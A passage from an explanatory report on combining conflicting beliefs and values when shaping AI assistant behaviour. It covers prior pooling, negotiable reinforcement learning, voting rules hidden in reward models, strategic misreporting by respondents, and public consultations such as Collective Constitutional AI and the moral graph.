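The factions might agree more easily if they admitted they were unsure. A faction might treat a range of forecasts as plausible and prefer one option to another only if it does better under all of them. Nakamura recounts a 2016 result by Danan and colleagues that a group of such factions can follow the Pareto principle without ignoring anyone if their ranges overlap. For example, if the autonomy faction's range is 45% to 80% and the protection faction's is 20% to 55%, the company can use forecasts between 45% and 55%.

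Nakamura shows that this solution is fragile. He proves that when people find some forecasts in their range more plausible than others, the group must ignore someone unless everyone agrees on a most plausible forecast. If one faction considers 60% most plausible and the other 59%, the group must give one of them no weight, however much their ranges overlap. His theorem still assumes that the group respects all unanimous preferences, including spurious ones, so it strengthens the case for restricting the Pareto principle.

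Uncertainty can also create spurious unanimity between people with the same range of beliefs. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025), two politicians, Ann and Bob, consider a reform. Ann would gain 30 units and Bob would lose 70 in one state of the world, and the reverse would happen in the other. Under the status quo, each gets 0. Both consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for the state that suits Ann. Ann can't conclude that the status quo is at least as good, because at 80% she would expect to gain 10 units from the reform. Bob can't either, because he would expect to gain 10 at 20%. A group that copied their shared hesitation couldn't conclude it either, even though the reform loses 40 units in total in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group that always respects shared hesitation must disregard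 somebody's tastes unless everyone has the same single forecast.

They therefore apply the principle only where people have the same tastes about the outcomes. Under this rule, for every combination of one plausible forecast from each person, the group's set of forecasts must include some weighted average of them. Suppose a reform would gain Ann and Bob 30 units each in one state and lose them 70 each in the other, so it is worth adopting only if the first state is at least 70% likely. Ann's range for that likelihood is 60% to 80% and Bob's is 20% to 30%. Neither can endorse the reform on every forecast in their range, but a group that kept only Ann's 80% would adopt it. The rule requires the group to also keep some forecast between 30% and 60%, which is too low to justify the reform. A designer who followed the rule could not drop a critic's forecasts and then report that everyone agreed.

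*Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) limits the group's set of priors to weighted averages of individual priors, so that the group adds no uncertainty beyond its members' disagreement. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, also study people who agree on the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. Such a group can respect shared hesitation without ignoring anyone, which suggests that differences in belief make agreement so difficult.

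### Two ways to average priors

Suppose the parties decide to *pool* their priors, meaning that they combine them into one. They could take a weighted average, which is *linear pooling*:

P(v) = w × P₁(v) + (1 − w) × P₂(v)

Or they could multiply the probabilities together, using the weights as exponents, which is *logarithmic pooling*:

P(v) ∝ P₁(v)^w × P₂(v)^(1 − w)

Suppose Priya's original prior of 90% for autonomy and her critic's 10% get equal weight, and a respondent gives an answer that is four times as likely if she puts autonomy first. The result can depend on whether Priya and the critic pool their probabilities before or after they update on that answer.

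| Method | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80% | 64% |
| Logarithmic | 80% | 80% |

Both methods combine the original priors into 50%, which the answer raises to 80%. If Priya and the critic update separately first, they reach 97% and 31%, and the plain average is 64%. Logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds instead. The answer adds the same amount to both people's log-odds, so this method gives 80% whether they pool before or after updating.

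The order could change the assistant's reply to the climber. With the scores used earlier, the assistant should comply at 80% and warn him at 64%, so anyone who decided when to pool linearly could influence the reply.

Priya and the critic can also reach the 80% from pooling first if they update separately and then take a weighted average. Suppose that people who put autonomy first give the observed answer 80% of the time and others give it 20% of the time. Priya's prior then gave that answer a probability of 74%, and the critic's gave it 26%. Weighting their updated beliefs by those probabilities gives an average of 80%. Pooling first therefore gives more influence to whoever predicted the answer better, while an unweighted average of the updated beliefs ignores how well each of them predicted it.

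The two methods also give very different results when one party assigns a probability of zero. If the critic gave autonomy no chance, linear pooling would turn his 0% and Priya's 90% into 45%, and later answers could raise the figure towards 100%. If they each updated first and then averaged their results with equal weights, his zero would never change, so the average could never exceed 50%. Logarithmic pooling would give the critic a veto, because it multiplies the priors and anything multiplied by zero is zero. A prior of one in a million would have almost the same effect, giving autonomy 0.3% under logarithmic pooling compared with 45% under linear pooling, so a party could gain a lot by exaggerating.

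The result of logarithmic pooling also depends on how the parties divide up the hypotheses. Suppose both give autonomy 20%, but Priya gives the climber's safety 70% and the rescuers' safety 10%, while the critic reverses those two figures. Pooling all three hypotheses logarithmically raises autonomy to 27%. If the parties merge the two kinds of safety first, autonomy stays at 20%. Linear pooling gives 20% either way.

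Linear pooling before the first answer seems better for value elicitation. It keeps every hypothesis that some party takes seriously, and the order of pooling and updating causes no trouble if the parties agree in advance to update only the pooled prior. But no pooling method replaces sharing evidence. In the earlier example, where each faction had privately heard a different answer and moved to 80%, both methods would leave the pool at 80%, even though the two answers together justify 94%.

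### Negotiable reinforcement learning

Pooling first gives accurate forecasters more influence over the group's beliefs, while *negotiable reinforcement learning* also gives them more influence over its goals. Critch (2017) proved the central result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, which concerns a machine that acts for several parties with different beliefs and utilities. The parties choose the machine's policy before it observes anything. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another, when each party judges by its own beliefs.

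*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to divide a cake. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20 units. But if it promises to give Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 27.

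A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities could not keep this promise. If Alice's weight were between one-third and two-thirds, it would always split the cake, and with a higher or lower weight it would give the whole cake to the same person every time. Critch and Russell show that breaking ties according to colour does not help either. To carry out the deal, the robot has to change the weights after seeing the cake:

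weight of a party after the observations ∝ its initial weight × the probability it gave to those observations

The robot also uses Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for Alice and Bob's to judge what is good for Bob. Because it never adopts one forecast for the whole group, it avoids the earlier impossibility result. If Alice and Bob shared the same beliefs, their weights would never change, and Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum would be correct.

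Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the idea in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. A simulated agent crossed a frozen lake on behalf of two parties who wanted it to reach different goals. The first party believed the agent would always move as intended, and the second believed each move had a 20% chance of failing. In a world where moves never failed, the agent first headed for the second party's goal. After eight successful moves, which multiplied the first party's relative weight by about six, it turned towards the first party's goal. In a slippery world, the agent's first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so it immediately lost all its influence.

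### Should bad forecasters lose their say?

These papers do not apply the theorem to surveys of values, but it seems to imply, uncomfortably, that if the machine observes respondents' answers, a party that predicts those answers badly will lose influence over what the machine does.

Suppose the autonomy faction expects 80% of respondents to put autonomy first, and the protection faction expects 20%. They start with equal weights and interview three people before choosing a reply for the climber. Each faction cares about the reply but not about what the respondents think, just as Alice and Bob don't care about the colour of the cake. Each answer quadruples one faction's weight relative to the other's, so the Pareto optimal policy is to comply if most respondents put autonomy first and refuse otherwise. Each faction expects 8.96 units from this policy, compared with 8 and 6 from a fixed warning.

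The advantage exists only in their forecasts. A warning gives the two factions 14 units in total, while complying or refusing gives them 10. The cake deal has the same defect, since a whole cake is worth 30 units in total and two halves are worth 40. No shared forecast would make both Alice and Bob prefer the deal to an even split. Their agreement is therefore spurious unanimity, and the policy's Pareto optimality is a weak reason to adopt it.

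The change in influence can also be extreme. In the earlier example with the same two forecasts, 7 answers out of 10 shifted the moderator's odds 256-fold, and the factions' weights move just as fast. If the public is evenly divided, chance alone might produce a count of 54 to 46 after 100 interviews, which would give one faction about 65,000 times as much weight as the other.

One objection is that a party should not lose its say over values because it forecasts public opinion badly. The protection faction might represent the volunteers who would have to rescue the climber. If the volunteers misjudge how many people agree with them, they still face the same danger, and the survey does not show that their safety matters less.

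Critch acknowledges that the proof links facts to values in a way that many people consider a mistake. It treats the parties' weights as probabilities in an imaginary world where either the first party's beliefs are true and its utilities are right, or the second party's are. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Critch said he does not regard the result as a recommendation. He worried that people might sign up to such a system because it looked good according to their own beliefs, and then suffer because those beliefs were wrong.

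Critch argues that such deals are worth studying because they can keep parties from walking away. If the protection faction could get 7 units by building its own assistant, it would reject a fixed warning worth 6 but accept a deal that it expects to be worth 8.96. Critch is concerned with higher-stakes cases, such as two countries that might otherwise race to build competing AI systems. A party that understood the terms and still preferred them to its alternatives would have less reason to complain if it lost.

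This defence does not apply to people who never agreed to the terms, such as most of those an assistant affects. It also requires the parties to know one another's beliefs and have no wish to revise their own, which Critch and Russell call a critical assumption. Critch told Filan that people in a lasting disagreement can usually find some misunderstanding or difference in information if they keep talking. Desai and colleagues note that a losing party may also be tempted to stop cooperating. In the frozen lake experiment, the second party's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned away from that party's goal.

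The company could instead let accuracy change the weights on forecasts while keeping the weights on values fixed. After 7 of 10 respondents put autonomy first, it would be almost certain of the autonomy faction's forecast, but each faction would keep half the influence over the reply, and the assistant would still warn the climber. If both factions thought the assistant should do whatever the public wants, the answers could properly change the reply, because they would help the assistant meet a goal the factions share.

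With fixed weights, the factions give up a deal that both prefer, and one of them may walk away. Sharing transcripts first would reduce this risk, since factions with more similar forecasts have less to bet on. If they still disagreed, they could bet money on the survey without involving the climber. They would also have to agree on the fixed weights. Critch points out that a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality isn't enough to choose the weights.

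## How should conflicting values be combined?

Even if the company learned exactly what every respondent values, Nadia and Tom's normative dispute about the climber would remain. If the company tried to avoid the dispute by feeding all the answers into a standard training program, the program would apply a voting rule that nobody had chosen.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose five people rank the three replies. Three put plain help first, then warned help, then refusal. The other two put warned help first, then refusal, then plain help. Plain help beats each of the other replies head-to-head by three votes to two. The *Borda count* instead gives a reply two points for each person who ranks it first and one point for each who ranks it second.

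| Reply | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain help | 6 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Warned help | 3 | 4 | 7 | 70% |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 | 2 | 20% |

Warned help wins by 7 points to 6. If a designer splits these rankings into paired comparisons and fits a single Bradley–Terry model to them, warned help wins again, scoring 0.31 units higher than plain help. The model predicts that people will choose warned help over plain help 58% of the time, although only 40% of these people would choose it.

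Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of why this happens. When the model fits the data as well as it can, its predicted win rate for each reply equals the reply's actual win rate. A reply that won more often overall must therefore score higher, even if it lost to its closest rival.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard reward learning can rank replies by their Borda count. The proof assumes that the designer has unlimited comparisons, with pairs drawn uniformly at random, and that the reward model is trained without information about who gave which answer. It also assumes that the model can give each reply any score, with a penalty on large scores to ensure a single best fit. Halpern and colleagues' version of the proof still holds if the designer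 shows some replies more often than others, but a reply then gains more from beating the replies shown most often.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the model. This replaces the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks replies by how many of these votes they win. Plain help would then come first. A step that looks like data cleaning can therefore change the winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every training objective of this kind amounts to a collective decision rule.

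Later training magnifies small differences in the scores. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(tilt strength × difference in their scores). With a tilt strength of 10, an assistant that initially gave all three replies equally often would end up giving warned help about 95% of the time.

Real reward models also fail the condition about free scores, because they must score replies that nobody has judged. Suppose a model's only input is how cautious a reply is, with plain help at −1, help with a warning at 0 and refusal at 1, and its score is a multiple of that number. Help with a warning will always come second, even if every respondent ranks it first. Ge and colleagues proved that a model whose scores are weighted sums of features can also reverse a unanimous preference, even when different weights would have matched it.

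Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, tried to reduce such failures by letting each reply's score depart from the weighted sum and penalising the departures. These departures can't carry over to new replies, so only the weighted sum is usable in practice. On a dataset of real preferences, the weighted sum fitted this way contradicted unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than the standard fit.

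### Choosing a voting rule deliberately

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the rule openly, using *social choice theory*, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Researchers in this field state the properties they want a rule to have, called axioms, and work out which rules have them. People who disagree about the climber can then debate which rule to use before they know which side it will favor.

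One useful axiom is that near-copies of an option should not affect whether it wins. Suppose the designer of the five-person survey adds a reworded version of plain help, and everyone ranks it just below the original. With four replies, the Borda count gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Plain help now beats warned help by 11 points to 9. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide which replies count as close.

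Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet three requirements at once, unless it copies one person's ranking. The rule must produce a complete and consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are, follow any unanimous preference, and rank any two options based only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violates the last requirement. If the designer removed refusal from the survey, plain help would beat warned help by three points to two, even though nobody had changed their mind.

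Respected voting rules can also disagree. Conitzer and colleagues describe 23 voters who prefer A to B by 12 votes to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8, so every option loses to another. The Borda count picks C. Instant run-off voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, picks A. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority and picks B.

A *maximal lottery* chooses among the alternatives at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the lottery on average. For these voters, the chances would be 27% for A, 64% for B and 9% for C. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model on the same principle. The assistant's behaviour would then reflect some of the disagreement, but two climbers with the same request might receive different replies by chance.

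### Total welfare

Rankings don't show how strongly people feel. A designer who wants to account for this can choose the reply with the highest average utility, which also follows from Harsanyi's theorem if everyone has equal weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an assistant that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for low-income students. A minority learn from that information that they can afford to go. Including it gives the higher average utility, but an assistant trained by reward learning would leave it out.

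Siththaranjan and colleagues show that reward learning ranks replies by average utility if individuals' deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every reply, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition fails in the Pell Grant example. The researchers also prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the correct ranking.

For example, suppose that a fifth of students rate the grant information at 1 and some other content at 0, while the rest rate the information at 0 and the other content at 0.1. The average utility of the information is 0.20, two and a half times that of the other content. If each student answers according to a Bradley–Terry model in which utility differences are multiplied by 5, they will choose the information in 50.1% of comparisons overall, so the two options will look almost equally good.

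Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure such losses by a method's *distortion*. This is the highest average utility that anyone could have achieved, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person answers by her own Bradley–Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by β. The number of people is unlimited, but each makes only one comparison. Every method then has a distortion of at least

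(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

If β is 5, this is about 2.5, so every method has some populations in which it achieves only about 40% of the best average utility. Nash learning comes close to this limit when β is large. The distortion of the Borda count, and so of standard reward learning, is at least about twice as high.

Gölz and colleagues found much worse results when training also had to keep the assistant close to its original behaviour, as developers usually require. The distortion of the standard method could then grow exponentially with β. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this growth to a mismatch between the replies people compared and the replies the original model tends to give. If there is no mismatch and the method limits how large rewards can be, distortion grows only in proportion to β. A designer can therefore reduce the risk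 by asking people to compare replies that the original model is likely to give.

These bounds describe the worst case and don't show how much welfare a typical population loses. A designer who interviews people at length can also keep each person's answers together. Halpern and colleagues report that in some models, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify how preferences are distributed, if the designer doesn't pool the answers first.

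Even with perfect information, comparing different people's utilities would still be a problem. Maximising the total also gives the most influence to people with the most intense preferences. That is welcome when they are students who need a grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous when they are extremists.

### Protecting those who lose most

A high average can coexist with serious losses for a few people. Suppose that 90% of respondents put autonomy first and score plain help 10 and warned help 8, while the other 10% put protection first and score them 0 and 6. Plain help has the higher average, at 9 against 7.8. A designer who maximises the score of the worst-off group would instead choose warned help, which raises the minority's score by six points and lowers everyone else's by two.

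Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related idea on data in which some people had judged replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick an assistant into helping with something harmful. They then trained a model to estimate a range of possible scores for each reply, and judged the reply by a score near the bottom of that range. One version of this method reduced the 25% to 13% and was only two percentage points less accurate at predicting which replies people found helpful.

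The rule puts no limit on how much others must give up. If a warning raised the minority's score from 0 to 0.1 and lowered everyone else's by nine points, the rule would still require it. The result also depends on how the designer divides people into groups. With smaller groups, it is more likely that one of them will have very unusual views, and if each person is a group, one respondent who can't bear any risk may determine the reply for everyone.

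A designer can choose a position between the two rules with a *power mean*. If each group g has a share w of the population and suffers a loss s, the combined loss is

(Σ w_g × s_g^p)^(1/p)

This is the average loss when p is 1, and it approaches the largest loss as p grows. If we measure losses from a perfect score of 10, plain help is better for the population above when p is below about 1.5, and warned help is better when p is higher.

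The designer could ask people which p they favour, but their answers may depend on how the question is asked. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, describe a search that usually finds p within ten comparisons, and they tried it on four language models. In a disaster-relief scenario, the models ended up near the average-loss rule when the search began there, but tended to give more weight to the worst-off when it began at the other extreme. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody has shown that people would respond the same way.

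### Different assistants for different people

Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and decide to eat separately. A company could likewise train several assistants, or one that adapts to each user. The climber would get plain help if he wanted it, and a cautious user would get warnings. This approach is attractive for questions of style and for risks that fall mainly on the user, because nobody has to be outvoted.

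It works less well when other people bear the consequences, as the rescuers would. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate assistants could divide people unnecessarily and come into conflict with one another. Halpern and colleagues note that a personalised assistant could narrow what its user reads and reinforce what they already think. One less drastic option is to present several views in one reply, but an assistant that has to decide whether to help can't always do this.

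### Principles that different outlooks can accept

People with different moral views may accept the same principle for different reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this an *overlapping consensus*. For example, someone who values autonomy may want the assistant to describe the dangers of the climb accurately because a free choice requires information. Someone who values protection may want the same because informed climbers have fewer accidents. Their agreement need not depend on conflicting forecasts, unlike the two gentlemen's agreement to duel.

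Such agreement would give more people a reason to accept the result even when they lose on a particular question. But principles that everyone accepts are often too general to settle hard cases. Nadia and Tom could both endorse respect for informed choices and concern for human life, yet still disagree about whether to help. The moral graph, a public exercise described in the next section, is designed to find more specific agreement.

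Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles as voters. Each possible reply would get a rating under each principle, and a rule would combine the ratings. A company could use this to apply a list of principles more openly, but it would need to decide how much weight to give each principle.

### Probabilities for moral theories

Philosophers have studied a similar problem for one person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. She assigns each theory a *credence*, the probability she gives to its being correct. One proposal is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. Each option gets a score under each theory, based on how strongly that theory supports it, and she chooses the option with the highest average score, weighted by her credences. The strongest argument for this is that it treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. A small chance that an action is gravely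 wrong can be a reason to avoid it, just as a small chance of an accident can.

Suppose the scores used earlier for the climber now come from two moral theories, one based on autonomy and one on protection. As before, Priya should choose plain help if she gives the autonomy theory 80%, and a critic who gives it 20% should choose refusal.

This is the same problem of a disputed prior, but here the designer can't rely on respondents' answers to resolve it. Interviews can show how many people accept the autonomy theory, but that is evidence for the theory only if the designer assumes that people tend to be right about morality. Priya's critic may reject that assumption, so she and the critic could read the same million transcripts and still assign the theory probabilities of 80% and 20%.

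Even if people agree on the credences, the theories may not use the same scale. Suppose Priya and her critic both settle on 50%, which makes warned help the best reply. Multiplying the protection theory's scores by less than a third would make plain help the best reply, and multiplying them by more than two would make refusal the best. Tripling a theory's scores has the same effect as tripling its odds, so a theory with a credence of only 1% would determine the best reply if its scores were about 200 times larger. One solution is to rescale every theory's scores to cover the same range, but this assumes that the stakes are equal under each theory.

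William MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016) proposes another solution for theories that only rank the options, which is to give each theory votes in proportion to its credence and use the Borda count. If a theory with 60% credence ranks the replies as the three respondents did, and one with 40% credence ranks them as the two did, warned help wins for the same reason as before.

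Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a *moral parliament*, in which each theory has imaginary delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain. Suppose theory X has 60% of the seats and theory Y has 40%, and they disagree about climbers and about recreational drugs. Winning on climbers is worth 2 units to X and 10 to Y, while winning on drugs is worth 10 to X and 2 to Y. With simple majority voting, X would win both and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom suggested that the delegates should act as if each side's chance of winning a vote were equal to its share of the seats. Without a deal, X would then expect 7.2 units and Y 4.8. If X gives way on climbers and Y gives way on drugs, each gets 10, so both accept the deal.

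The deal would still benefit both theories if all of Y's scores were a hundred times larger, so the parliament doesn't need to compare their scales. But the seats depend on the credences, and the deals depend on which issues are on the agenda and how the delegates bargain. A designer who expects a dispute about the credences could report the range of credences for which a reply stays best, as she could with a disputed prior.

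### Why respondents may exaggerate

So far, this section has assumed that everyone answers honestly. But if respondents know how a company will combine their answers, some can gain by misreporting. The respondent in the earlier example had a true value of 2, but her estimate after four answers was 1.0 because the prior pulled it towards the population average. If she answers as a person at 4 would, her estimate will be 2.0, which is correct. If everyone doubles their answers in this way and the designer fits the prior to the results, the population will look more varied than it is. The prior will then pull less strongly, and her estimate will be 3.2 instead of 2.0.

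Exaggeration can also work without a prior. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10, while two others give it 6. If she reports 3, the average is 5, but if she reports 0, it falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median is 6 either way, so using it would give her no reason to lie.

The Borda count is open to a different tactic. If two of the three people who prefer plain help falsely rank warned help last, warned help drops from 7 points to 5, and plain help wins with 6. Standard reward learning behaves like a Borda count, so people could use the same tactic in paired comparisons by claiming to prefer refusal to warned help.

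### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that ordinary voting rules can almost never be strategyproof. Suppose a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, at least three options can win, and people may rank the options in any order. If the rule is strategyproof, it must be a dictatorship, which always picks the same person's favourite.

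*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize* (2026) notes that the theorem covers only deterministic rules based on rankings. It doesn't rule out a majority vote between two options, or a rule that picks a respondent at random and adopts her favourite. It doesn't apply to the median in the example because the evaluators want the final rating to be as close as possible to their own, which restricts the rankings they can hold. The theorem also doesn't show that people will find a useful lie. They often need to know how others will answer, although Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on people not knowing this.

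Each solution has a drawback. If the company picked one of the five respondents at random and followed that person's first choice, it would give plain help with 60% probability and warned help with 40%. But it could never choose a compromise that was everybody's second choice.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the problem to training language models. They show that one dishonest person can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method by claiming to care greatly about a feature that matters to nobody. They also prove that with k people, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare. With 1,000 respondents, that is 0.1%. This worst case arises when the method follows one person whose wishes conflict with everyone else's, or when it considers only two actions, both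 nearly worthless.

Their own method gives up exact strategyproofness. It estimates each person's weights separately and takes the median for each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. People can gain only a little by lying, and the gain shrinks as each person answers more questions. But part of the method's guaranteed limit on lost welfare grows with the number of people, and if that number doubles, each person must answer four times as many questions to keep that part constant.

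The method also assumes that the designer can adjust every feature of the assistant's behaviour independently. This may be unrealistic in the climber's case, because a reply that gives him more useful detail about the route may also be less cautious. Other researchers have proposed paying people in ways that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this often impractical.

### Who has standing?

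A designer can't apply any of these rules until she has decided whose values count. In the five-person example, plain help wins a majority vote and warned help wins the Borda count. Suppose the company adds two volunteer rescuers who rank refusal first, then warned help, then plain help. Warned help now beats plain help by four votes to three and refusal by five to two, and it also wins the Borda count. Both rules now produce the same winner because the company changed the list of voters.

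Conitzer and colleagues start from the people the system will affect. When there are too many to ask, a designer can select a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their votes. Small children and animals may need someone else to speak for them. Developers have often recruited people through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. These platforms make it easy to find respondents but don't ensure that they represent those affected.

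Being affected also doesn't settle how much weight each person should get. Democratic elections weight every voter equally, but Conitzer and colleagues question whether that norm should apply here, since some evaluators have more experience than others. Experience could justify giving mountain guides more weight on how dangerous the route is. It is a weaker reason to give them more say in whether an adult may accept that danger. The climber and the rescuers have a different claim to extra weight, because they could die.

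The company can check how much the result depends on its choice of voters by calculating it for several groups, such as climbers, rescuers and a random sample of adults, under more than one rule. If helping with a warning wins every time, the company can act without deciding who has the strongest claim. If the results differ, it should publish them along with its choice of voters and rule, so that critics can tell whether they object to the voters or the rule.

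## What have public exercises in setting AI behaviour found?

AI companies and outside researchers have held several consultations on how assistants should behave. In each one, the organisers decided whom to ask, what to show them and how much agreement to require. These decisions made some results more likely than others before anyone had answered, as a prior would, though none of the organisers wrote one down.

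### A constitution drawn up by vote

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the answers into training material. Their method builds on constitutional AI, in which a language model chooses which of two replies better follows a written list of principles, the constitution, and developers use its choices to train an assistant.

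The organisers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. The organisers removed duplicates and anything nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which cut the list from 1,127 statements to 275.

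Polis divided the participants into two groups according to how they voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. The organisers then gave each statement a score, called *group-aware consensus*:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

If the smaller group mostly rejects a statement, the score is low however popular the statement is with everyone else. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' shares of agreement protects a minority that forms its own group, but not one scattered across both. A principle that 10% of each group rejects still scores 0.81, which was enough to pass.

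About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic was using. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the assistant should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Raters found the two about equally helpful. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored slightly higher on harmlessness, a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

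So the constitution made some difference, but these tests don't show that the public model did what the public had asked. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025), which covers writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a particular principle.

The organisers made several choices that someone who disputes the result could question. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because participants in a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, about four in ten Americans had not heard of ChatGPT. If the people they excluded hold different views about what a chatbot should do, the sample was less representative than its demographics suggest.

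The organisers also wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what a suitable rule looked like, and took seven of them from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They think the seeds made little difference because participants added so many other statements, but they did not test this by running the exercise with different seeds. Moderation removed some genuine opinions too, including a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the organisers considered beyond the model's abilities. An assistant that can send email could do this, so whether it should is now a practical question.

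The cut-off for consensus had an even weaker connection to what people valued. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, because they wanted the two models to be comparable and the training to work without changes. This put the cut-off at 0.723, just above the median score of 0.70. A statement with 85% support in both groups would have narrowly missed it. If the 38,252 votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each statement received about 139, with roughly 50 from the smaller group. Sampling error alone could then easily move the score of a statement with 85% support by 0.05, enough to determine whether it was included.

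The number of groups also affects the ranking. Suppose 95% of group A and 78% of group B support one statement, while 80% of group A and 92% of group B support another. The first ranks higher, by 0.741 to 0.736. If the program had split group B into two groups with identical views, the second would rank higher, by 0.677 to 0.578, because group B's opinion would count twice.

The median statement was not very divisive, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 means everyone votes the same way and 1 means an even split. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of common ground, but note that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. In the climber's case, a consensus rule could leave the dispute unsettled. If 90% of one group and 60% of the other want the assistant to respect an adult's decision to take a legal risk, that statement scores 0.54 and is excluded. A statement in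 favour of discouraging extreme risks might be excluded because too few people in the first group support it. The model would then have to decide from more general principles, which the organisers left it to weigh against one another.

They published their data and recommended testing how much the result depends on such choices, but did not do so themselves.

### Interviews that look for wiser values

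Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that the statements Polis ranks highest are often too vague to guide a model. For example, one principle in the public constitution favoured whichever response had the most good qualities. Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, replaces statements with interviews. They tried it with 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the trial, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's first report on it.

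Each participant chose one of three situations: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks a chatbot what to do, a parent wants a ten-year-old to do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. GPT-4 then asked what the chatbot should consider. If a participant answered with a rule or a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. The aim was to find out what participants pay attention to when they make that kind of choice.

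GPT-4 then wrote a *values card*, which has a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to. The card leaves out anything that is only a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that they can talk intimately there, but she values only the intimate talk for its own sake. The participant could ask for changes until she was satisfied. The program merged cards that appeared to describe the same value.

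Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. If most people who judged a transition said yes, the program drew an arrow from the first value to the second and recorded the context in which it applied. The cards and arrows together form the *moral graph*. The program then used PageRank, a method designed for ranking web pages, to find the winning value in each context. A value ranks highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from values that rank highly themselves.

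The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues claim that the graph settles some disagreements that a vote would not. In the homework case, participants judged that a person who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity produces it more effectively. A vote would have recorded only how many people favoured each value. Other disagreements disappear because the two values apply in different contexts. When a disagreement is not resolved in either way, the graph makes no recommendation. Klingefjord and colleagues say this happened about 4% of the time.

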